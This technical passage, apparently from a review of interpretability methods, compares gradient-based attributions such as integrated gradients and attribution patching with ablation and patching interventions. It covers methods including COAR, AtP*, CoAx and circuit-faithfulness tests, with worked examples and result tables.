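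The IG scores sum to 3.5, the part of the output that passes through at least one block. The leave-one-out losses sum to 4.5, because they count the two-block route twice. Dividing the second sum by the first gives about 1.3, the average length of the routes that use any block, weighted by their contributions. In a linear network, we can therefore compute this average without listing the routes. However, if large positive and negative contributions cancel, the ratio can fall outside the range of actual lengths.

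Now open each gate fully with probability *t*, independently of the others, and close it otherwise. A route survives only if all of its *k* gates are open, which has probability *t*ᵏ. (The formula for deleted blocks is the version with a fixed number of deletions.) This gives a way to estimate both quantities by sampling masks. To score block *i*, draw a random mask for the other blocks and measure the loss from closing block *i*:

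- With *t* = 1 for every mask, the result is the leave-one-out effect.
- With a new *t* between 0 and 1 for every mask, the average is the Shapley value, by Owen's theorem. It equals the IG score here because no gate is multiplied by itself.

In the example, closing block 1 lowers the output by 0.5 if block 2 is closed and by 1.5 if it is open. With a random *t*, each case occurs half the time, so the average drop is 1.

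We can also estimate the leave-one-out effect of block *i* by sampling routes uniformly, averaging their contributions (counting routes that don't pass through block *i* as 0), and multiplying by the total number of routes. Dividing each contribution by *k* before averaging gives an estimate of IG instead.

Sampling routes uniformly works badly in a deep network. Suppose that each of 54 linear blocks multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result to the residual stream. An input of 1 then gives an output of 1.1⁵⁴, or about 172, and routes that pass through 10 or fewer blocks supply about 99% of it. But fewer than two in a million randomly drawn routes are that short, and a typical one passes through 27 blocks and contributes 10⁻²⁷. A better method is to sample a fixed number of routes of each length and multiply their average contribution by the number of routes of that length, as Veit and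 colleagues did with gradients. In this network every block has a leave-one-out effect of 15.6 and an IG score of 3.2, so the two measures can differ by a factor of about five even when all the blocks are identical.

The rule fails once a block is nonlinear. If the second block squares what it reads, the output is

*F* = 1 + 0.5*g*₁ + *g*₂(1 + 0.5*g*₁)² = 1 + 0.5*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₁*g*₂ + 0.25*g*₁²*g*₂.

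The term *g*₁*g*₂ is now an interaction between the route through both blocks and the route through block 2 only, so there is no single route length to divide it by. The last term contains *g*₁ twice, so IG and the average over random masks no longer agree. IG gives the blocks 1.17 and 1.58, while random masks give 1.125 and 1.625. In a transformer, closing an early head also changes the later attention weights, which Dong and colleagues' sum treats as fixed.

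### Regression on random ablations

A set of scores can serve as a prediction of what happens when several components go at once. In the linear example, adding the two leave-one-out losses predicts an output of 0 with both blocks off. The true output is 1, which the IG scores predict correctly because of completeness. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, choose scores specifically to make such predictions. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works as follows:

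1. Ablate a random subset of the components and record the model's output on one example.
2. Repeat this many thousands of times with new subsets of the same size.
3. Fit the outputs by least squares as a constant plus the sum of the scores of the components left on.

The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and ablation sets a component's weights to zero.

| Network | Components | Share ablated | Random ablations |
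|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

If every component is on independently with probability *t*, then with enough samples the fitted score of a component is the average output with it on minus the average output with it off. That is the slope in Owen's integral at a single value of *t*. For linear blocks, a route of length *k* therefore counts *t*ᵏ⁻¹ towards each of its blocks. Ablating 10% of the components corresponds to *t* = 0.9. COAR is then close to the leave-one-out effect for short routes, but it credits each block with much less of a long one:

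| Share of a route's contribution credited to each block | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression, 5% ablated | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Regression, 10% ablated | 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| IG | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear function, but weights subsets by size so that the scores approximate Shapley values. COAR keeps the same number of components on in every sample, so one can add any number to all the scores and adjust the constant term to compensate without changing the predictions. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores.

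Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random ablations by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. COAR beat conductance, internal influence, leave-one-out effects and a gradient estimate on all three networks, including at ablation fractions it hadn't been fitted on. We can't infer much about IG applied to gates from the comparison with conductance and internal influence, since both integrate along a line in input space and neither is meant to predict the effect of zeroing weights. The comparison with leave-one-out effects is more informative, because those effects are measured with every other component intact and become less relevant as more components are ablated.

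COAR takes more computation than ablating every component separately. For one image, it uses 200,000 forward passes on the vision transformer, compared with about 83,000 for separate ablation. On ResNet-18, it uses more than 20 times as many passes as separate ablation.

### Masks that should change nothing

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use random masks to split a network's weights into parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of the incoming vector and writes one direction of the outgoing one. For every input, small trained networks also predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number *g* from 0 to 1. One training step has three parts:

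1. Draw each subcomponent's gate at random between its *g* and 1.
2. Run the model with these gates.
3. Penalise any difference from the original output, and penalise high values of *g*.

Other terms in the loss keep the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. An importance of 0 means that the gate can take any value, in any combination with the other permitted values, without changing the output. Causal importance is therefore not a share of the output, as a few cases with two components make clear:

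| Case | Loss when ablated alone | IG | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 for one, 0 for the other |
| They contribute +1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 |

In the second case, one of the components must stay on, but it doesn't matter which. In the third, removing either one alone has an effect, but removing both has none.

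If the output stays constant for all permitted gate values, its slope is zero throughout that region, so any integration path that stays inside the region gives the unimportant subcomponents a score of 0. But a score of 0 along one line doesn't show that the output is constant, because positive and negative slopes can cancel along the line, and the output may change at other combinations of gates.

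The method replaces an earlier one that used gradient attributions to choose which components to train on each input. When the attributions were wrong, the earlier method trained the wrong components. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that learned importances are probably much better estimates than even integrated gradients would provide. On small networks with known structure, the new method recovered the right directions almost perfectly and their lengths to within about 3%.

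In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found that random masks were too weak a test. Random masks control the average error, but the output should stay the same for every permitted mask, and a rare mask can cause a much larger error than a typical one. The team therefore added worst-case masks, using gradient ascent on the gates to make the error as large as possible.

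They use a deliberately bad decomposition to explain why many masks are needed. Suppose each training example had its own component, which gave the right output when all the others were off. Switching off all the "unimportant" components together would leave every output correct, even though the components have nothing to do with how the model works. Leaving some of them partly on would reveal this, because they would interfere.

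Their decomposition has 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are ever used and an average of 205 are used at each token position. Random masks raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. With a search for worst-case masks, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps but 25 after 160. The decomposition is therefore robust to typical masks, but not to those found by a long search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because it would rule out some decompositions that seem valid.

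The choice of mask also affects how small an explanation looks. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Just 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">" when all the others were fully off, but the same 14 failed completely under worst-case masks. The 2026 paper still relies on gradients to draw the connections between subcomponents, but warns that gradients tend to underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

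### Learning an order of components

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced, learns one score per component for a whole dataset. It leads a public benchmark for finding circuits. The scores start at zero, and each training step works as follows for *N* components:

1. Draw a budget *k* at random between 1 and *N* − 1.
2. Set the gate of component *i* to *σ*(*s*ᵢ + *c*), where *s*ᵢ is its score, *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *c* is the number that makes the gates sum to *k*.
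3. Run the clean prompt, with each component's output mixed with its value from the corrupted run according to its gate.
4. Compute the loss and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

A larger budget opens every gate further, so components that are mostly open at a small budget stay mostly open at a larger one.

Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of this training is, on average, a form of IG:

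1. All scores are zero at the start, so every gate equals *t* = *k*/*N*. This puts the mask on the straight line that IG uses for gates.
2. The derivative of *σ* at that point is *t*(1 − *t*), so a small increase in one score opens its gate by *t*(1 − *t*) times that increase.
3. The gates must still sum to *k*, so the others close slightly. The update for component *i* is therefore proportional to its slope minus the average slope of all components.
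4. Averaging over random budgets means averaging over *t*, which gives an integral along the line.

For a metric that training tries to raise, the expected first update is

(*η*/6) × (weighted IG score of component *i* − average weighted IG score),

with an error of order 1/*N*. Here *η* is the learning rate, and the weight is 6*t*(1 − *t*), which averages 1 over the line. It is largest in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. For linear blocks, this credits each block with 6/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)) of a route of length *k*. That is the same as IG for lengths 1 and 2 but only 0.14 instead of 0.20 for length 5. A different distribution of budgets changes the weight, and one choice gives ordinary IG.

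The line is straight in the gates but not in the activations, because a component's current output changes as earlier gates open. Differentiating with respect to the gates uses this current output, whereas EAP-IG multiplies by a fixed difference. The scores would therefore be complete across all layers without the weight and the subtraction of the average. Subtracting the average makes them sum to zero, and as in COAR, adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

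The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but the method uses Adam by default, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant. When the constant is tiny, the first step depends only on the gradient's sign, so a component's expected update depends on how often its slope is above average, not on how far above. A large constant restores the weighted IG. Arora and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did as well as Adam for heads and MLP blocks, but they raised the constant to 0.01 for finer components such as neurons.

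After the first step the gates differ, and the scores begin to carry information that IG lacks. Suppose the mask covers only two heads and one has a slightly higher score. If either head alone is enough, with an output of *g*₁ + *g*₂ − *g*₁*g*₂, each head's slope is 1 minus the other's gate. The higher-scoring head has the larger slope, so the gap between the scores grows. If both heads are needed, with an output of *g*₁*g*₂, each head's slope is the other's gate. The lower-scoring head then has the larger slope, so the gap shrinks. IG gives each head ½ in both cases.

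### Behaviour that runs through sampled text

All of these methods need an output that one can differentiate. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, every token is a random choice, and no gradient passes through that choice. Reinforcement learning has a standard solution, the policy gradient. Give each finished text a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The slope of the expected reward with respect to a gate is then the average over sampled texts of

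reward × the sum, over all tokens in the text, of the slope of the token's log-probability.

This requires the slope of a probability, which can be computed from the model, but not the slope of the reward. To combine it with IG, one samples texts at several gate values between 0 and 1, calculates this slope at each value, and averages the results. Apart from sampling error, the scores are complete, meaning that they sum to the expected reward with all gates open minus the expected reward with all gates closed.

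*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to neurons and learned features in models such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method moves the activations from a baseline such as zero to their actual values, averages the scores over a small set of questions, and multiplies the top-scoring components by a constant. The paper reports that this improved reasoning performance and that the scores approximated causal effects better than competing methods did.

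As written, though, Li and colleagues' formula samples texts from the unmodified model and changes only the token probabilities along the integration path, which breaks completeness. Suppose a component raises the probability of a correct first step from 0.5 to 0.9, and the answer is right exactly when that step is. Sampling new texts at each gate value gives the component the correct score of 0.4. Sampling only from the unmodified model gives 0.20 with their weights, which measure how much better a text did than expected. The formula also counts an activation's effect only on the next token, so it omits information that reaches later tokens directly through attention.

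Their intervention also tests something slightly different. IG describes the change from the baseline to the actual activation, while multiplying the activation by more than 1 goes beyond that range. If the effect has already saturated, amplifying a component with a high score may have no further effect.

The alternative is to ablate one component, generate new texts and compare success rates. With 1,000 texts per condition and a success rate near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so this method can detect only fairly large effects. It also needs a separate set of texts for each component, whereas the policy gradient scores all components from the same texts. But policy gradient estimates can also be very noisy for long reasoning, because one early token can change everything that follows.

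## Where attributions and interventions disagree

A gradient score can disagree with an intervention on the same component because the score is a poor estimate of the intervention's effect. More integration steps or a better formula can reduce this error.

Attributions and interventions can also disagree because they measure different things. An attribution gives each component a share of the output change that results from changing all the components together, so even an exactly calculated attribution can be a poor predictor of what happens when one component is ablated.

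### Three functions with the same scores

The second kind of disagreement occurs even with only two gates. Each function in the table is 0 when both gates are closed and 1 when both are open, and each entry applies to both gates.

| Function | Loss from closing one gate, other open | Gain from opening one gate, other closed | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: 1 − (1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
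| AND: *z*₁ × *z*₂ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sum: ½*z*₁ + ½*z*₂ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

IG gives ½ every time because each gate's slope averages ½ when both gates open together. These scores contain no estimation error, so more integration steps wouldn't change them.

A single gradient with both gates open is 0 for OR and 1 for AND, the same as the leave-one-out losses. The match is exact because each function is linear in each gate separately. Integrating along the joint line takes more computation and gives a score further from the ablation effect.

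We can distinguish the three functions by closing each gate alone and then both together. This is easy with two gates, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three to test.

### Self-repair

The OR function can also be written as *z*₁ + (1 − *z*₁)*z*₂. In this form, a primary head writes the answer, and a backup head writes it only to the extent that the primary doesn't. Some heads in language models behave roughly like this, and researchers call the behaviour self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

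Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for ablated ones in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. Three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Single ablations therefore understate the importance of both groups, and so would a perfect estimate of those ablations' effects.

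Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), looks for heads that become important once others are gone:

1. Choose a primary set, here the three name movers.
2. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure the size of the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the primary set, then the primary set plus the candidate, and measure the size of the difference.
4. Subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 3.

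The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so a change that moves every logit equally counts as zero. In the OR example, the backup has an effect of 0 in step 2 and 1 in step 3, while an irrelevant component has an effect of 0 in both.

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these can tell the two apart. They also prove that the signed change in a candidate's effect when other heads are removed is the sum of all its interactions with those heads, in pairs, triples or larger groups.

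They then ranked the 141 other heads and checked how high the eight known backups placed. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
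| CoAx | 0.941 |

The proof doesn't cover EAP-IG's poor result. In the OR example, IG on gates gives the backup an attribution of ½ because it uses gradients at points where the primary is partly closed. EAP-IG instead moves the embeddings towards a corrupted prompt, which still contains names to copy, so the name movers probably never switch off along the way and the backups stay dormant.

Two controls support CoAx. In the first, removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. In the second, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight more heads at their intact outputs so they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90 when those eight were the top heads in the CoAx ranking, 0.57 when they were the known backups, and 0.27 when they were random heads.

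The evidence is much weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, the average rank correlation between CoAx scores and measured repair was 0.12. The method also requires a primary set, so it can complete a partly known circuit but can't identify which heads to remove first.

### Interventions also disagree with each other

The effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

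Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and we measure damage as the squared error in its output.

- Replacing the output with the mean, 10, always gives an error of 1.
- Replacing it with the value from a random other input gives 0 or 4, for an average of 2.
- Replacing it with zero gives 81 or 121, for an average of 101.

All three replacements delete the same information. The differences between them come entirely from spoofing.

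Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better. The damage from a random replacement is an average over the damage from constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

The table compares six ablations of the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. For the median component, the last column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage from that row's ablation.

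| Ablation | Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal damage as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | Value on a random other prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over prompts with the names replaced | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Mean | Average over the task's prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | Value on the same prompt with other names | 1 | 88.9% |
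| Optimal | Constant that does the least damage | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, optimal ablation avoids about nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation causes. But it isn't right for every purpose. If a component outputs 10 on every input, mean, resample and optimal ablation have no effect, even if the model would fail without that constant. These ablations measure the information a component gives the model about a particular input, while zero ablation also tests whether the model relies on the component's usual output.

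The baseline in IG is a replacement value, like the value an ablation substitutes for an activation. An attribution with a zero baseline will therefore disagree with mean ablation even if both are computed exactly.

Patching and zero ablation can disagree in a network with no nonlinearity at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model whose decision is the sign of a sum. Take two components that both output −½ on one prompt and 1 on another. The sums are −1 and 2, so the decisions differ. Now intervene on one component in the first prompt:

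| Intervention | New sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in its value from the second prompt | ½ | Flips |
| Set it to zero | −½ | Stays the same |

Patching either component flips the decision, but ablating either one doesn't. Patching measures how much a component's output differs between the prompts, while zero ablation measures how much it contributes on one of them. Conversely, a component that outputs −1 on both prompts has no effect when patched, but ablating it changes the sum by 1.

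Khemais attributes the first case to redundancy, but a simpler description is that the patch moves the component three times as far. Nothing compensates for the change, and gradient estimates of both effects would be exact.

Real transformers depart from this sum, partly because ablating a head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer. Khemais measured this interaction in 39 ablations of small transformers. The sum predicted the ablated model's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

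### How large the estimation error is

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching of edges in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The correlation was weak (*R*² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

But scatter also flattens a line of best fit. If the line was fitted by ordinary least squares, the two figures imply that the estimates and the measured effects had almost the same spread, since 0.531/√0.27 is about 1.02. So most of the disagreement was about which edges had large effects, rather than a general twofold exaggeration.

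Attributions clearly overestimated the effects of some edges. When Syed and colleagues moved one outlying edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric's curve flattened along the way, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean end predicted too large a change.

The accuracy of attribution patching can also vary greatly between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the output of attention layers in the part of each model that generates movements. Attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with activation patching in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

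When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimated effects in four layers of π0.5 had the wrong sign and were far too small. They were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but barely changed the ordinary correlation. The two models take in instructions through different kinds of attention, but they also differ in other ways, so the cause is unclear.

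Zhang and Wang traced the source of the error in language models. They write the effect of changing an activation by *δ* as

effect = gradient · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder.

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. In the earlier example, where the metric is *a*² and ablation moves *a* from 3 to 0, the gradient term is −18 and the second term is 9. Their sum, −9, is exact because *a*² has no higher-order terms.

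The curvature of an MLP neuron's own activation function does not predict the second term. It differed from the curvature measured through the whole network by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature left errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond.

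Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier corrections fall short because they use only local information, but their evidence is about neurons. For the queries and keys of an attention head, the most important nonlinearity may well be the next step, the softmax.

### Correcting the softmax and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues correct this step in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. For each patched query or key, AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the earlier saturated example, patching reduced an attention weight by 0.498, while the gradient at the clean end predicted a drop of 0.015. AtP\* uses the actual drop of 0.498 and approximates only its effect on later computation. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

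AtP\* also tries to prevent errors from cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, the direct and indirect estimates cancel and the neuron appears irrelevant. Its GradDrop procedure blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the later layer leaves an estimate of 1, so the average is no longer zero. GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer.

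Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes it took to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives that patched components in groups. For attention components, most of the further improvement came from recalculating the softmax. GradDrop helped mainly on single prompts, because averaging over many prompts often removes the cancellation that occurs on one.

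The AtP\* paper also estimates how large a missed effect could be by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components. This can reveal some redundancy. If each component enters a subset with probability *p*, one member of an OR pair appears to have an effect of *p* instead of 0, because its partner is sometimes patched too. But the main tests use the effects of single patches as the ground truth, so AtP\* scores that matched those effects perfectly would still miss the dormant backups in GPT-2 small.

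### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the second term of their formula. They use a second backward pass to compute the product *Hδ* without building the full Hessian, then multiply it by *δ* to get the term. For large changes, they divide the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each one.

The saturated softmax shows why the steps matter. The true drop in the attention weight is 0.498.

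| Method | Estimated drop | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean end | 0.015 | 1 |
| Gradient and curvature at the clean end | 0.059 | 2 |
| Gradient and curvature, 5 steps | 0.488 | 10 |
| IG with 5 gradients at midpoints | 0.498 | 5 |

The curve is so flat at the clean end that even its curvature there gives little sign of the later drop. IG performs best here and uses half as many backward passes as the five-step correction. For smooth functions and small steps, the midpoint sum has about a quarter of the error of the same number of curvature-corrected steps.

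Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For IG, they moved one head at a time, in ten steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, 1 step | Curvature, 5 steps | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
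| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

On the John and Mary prompts with Pythia, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change was too large for one correction to handle. When both methods used the same number of backward passes, the five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine model and task pairs, and the correction was more accurate on the other two.

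IG left errors of 41% and 64% in the two rows on facts. This is puzzling because, by completeness, IG on a single head should converge to the exact patching effect. Curvature alone doesn't explain errors that stay this large. Ten steps may be too few to capture abrupt changes, or the calculation may not match the intervention exactly.

The practical case for the correction is also weaker than it looks, because it needs separate backward passes for every head. Patching a head takes one forward pass, which costs less and has no error. Zhang and Wang suggest saving work by correcting only unreliable estimates, which they flag with the score

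|*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2 × |gradient · *δ*|).

However, the score's numerator already contains the one-step correction, so anyone who has calculated the score for a component can apply it without further computation. Flagging therefore saves work only when the correction takes several steps. The flag is also imprecise. At the suggested threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but 64% of the flagged components were false alarms.

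### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses real patches to correct the estimates that nobody checks. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and patch a small sample from each group.
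3. Take the median error in the sample and add it to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
4. Spend the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates, and use their measured effects.

On the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 patches per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went only into checking the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower. The sample has to represent ordinary components. The error on two of the three Gemma tasks nearly doubled when the team instead used the median error of the largest estimates.

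Because step 3 adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, it can't change their order. Guided-AP found the ten largest effects almost perfectly with or without this step. It is therefore more useful for estimating the size of many small effects than for choosing which components to study.

A second version of the correction learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts. On factual questions, it cut the error in the components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, with no new patches on the prompts under study. On the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the training measurements came mainly from prompts where a component's estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical. Where the correction works, it must be used on an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as the measurements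 took.

### Corrections that answer a different question

RelP (relevance patching) changes the rules of the backward pass instead of estimating a patch more accurately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe its rules for Llama 3.1 8B:

- Treat attention weights and the scaling factor in normalization as constants.
- Treat the activation function *x* × *σ*(*x*) as *x* times a constant, where *σ* squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1.
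- Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals.

The last rule makes the scores complete. If the output is *x*₁ × *x*₂ and the input is (2, 3), gradient times input gives each factor 6, totaling 12. Halving these scores gives 3 and 3, which sum to the output of 6 and equal the IG scores from a zero baseline. But setting either factor to zero removes all 6, so the unhalved scores match the ablation effects. RelP also gives no credit to queries and keys, because it treats the attention weights as constants. AtP\* instead recalculates those weights.

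This trade-off can be worthwhile for finding circuits. In Arora and colleagues' tests on choosing singular or plural verbs, RelP outperformed IG in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten.

GIM (Edin et al.) changes the gradients through the softmax and normalization to account for a form of self-repair inside attention. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and a head attends to both. Lowering one token's attention score shifts weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same. Each score looks unimportant when changed alone, as with the inputs to the OR function.

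A method that credits both scores will disagree with single patches. In Zhang and Wang's tests on individual heads, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model and task pairs. On GPT-2's John and Mary prompts, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang note that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits rather than to score single components accurately, so these results don't count against it for that purpose.

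### A limit on what scores can reveal

In 2024 Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attribution methods, including IG and Shapley values, can do no better than guessing on local counterfactual questions, such as whether the output would rise if one feature changed slightly.

Two functions of a single feature can have the same attribution but respond in opposite directions to an intervention. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first rises steadily, while the second climbs to 1.5 at *x* = 1.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. A complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. Raising the feature slightly increases the first output and decreases the second, so any rule that predicts the direction of the change from the score alone must be wrong for one of them. Linearity extends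 the argument to sums of such functions.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The rule uses the scores but doesn't run the model again.
- The possible models include functions that can bend near the input without changing their values at the input or the baseline. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.
- The baseline lies outside the small region that the question is about.
- The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class.

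The last assumption limits what the theorem means in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but scores may still be informative about the networks that training produces. The correlation between gradient estimates and interventions was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, so a gradient estimate can track interventions closely, but one has to check that it does.

The theorem concerns using a score for one change in the input to answer a question about a different change. For a single feature, the objection disappears when the baseline and the intervention match the question. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1.9 gives the steadily rising function a score of 0.05 and the other function a score of −0.1, so the signs are now correct. But each score is just the difference between two outputs, which two runs of the model would give without any gradients. This agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues'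 advice to define the question concretely and then evaluate the model directly.

With several components, a matching baseline isn't enough to make attributions agree with interventions, even if the method is complete and linear and gives unused gates a score of 0. For example, the question might be what happens when one of two gates closes, while the baseline has both closed.

1. On the AND function *z*₁ × *z*₂, its scores must sum to 1. Call them *a* and 1 − *a*.
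2. On the function *a* × *z*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *z*₂, linearity and completeness force the same two scores.
3. Closing one gate of the AND function loses 1, whichever gate it is. In the weighted sum, closing the first loses *a* and closing the second loses 1 − *a*.

These two losses can't both be 1, so at least one gate has the same score in both functions but a different ablation effect, even though the baseline is the value the ablation uses.

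The reply works if only one gate moves while the other stays open. In that case, as with the single feature, running the model with the moving gate closed gives the same number directly.

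## Do the scores find faithful and stable circuits

Researchers often use scores to choose a circuit, not to predict the effect of a single change. A component's score then needn't match its ablation effect, as long as the top-ranked components can perform the task together. Researchers can check this by patching everything outside the circuit.

### From scores to a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps:

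1. Score every component, and average the scores over many pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Rank the components and keep the top *k*.
3. Run the clean prompt, but give every component outside the top *k* its value from the corrupted run.
4. Compare the metric with its value in the full model.

The comparison gives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted run) / (clean run − corrupted run)

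where each term is the value of the metric. For example, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the clean prompt and −2.5 on the corrupted one. A circuit that reaches 2.6 has a faithfulness of 5.1/6 = 0.85. A circuit that reaches 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25, which is possible if it leaves out components that lower the metric. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score to keep such components. Ranking by signed score would give circuits that perform better but resemble the model less.

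Even exact scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because the faithfulness test patches nearly all components at once. Suppose four heads, A, B, C and D, together raise the output from 0 to 3. Either A or B alone adds 2, and both together still add 2. C and D add 0.5 each.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Top two | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when ablated alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | C and D | 0.33 |
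| IG on gates | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A and B | 0.67 |

IG gives a better circuit than the exact measurements do, but the best pair is A and C, with a faithfulness of 0.83. A and B are interchangeable, so a symmetric method scores them equally, even though B adds nothing to a circuit that already contains A.

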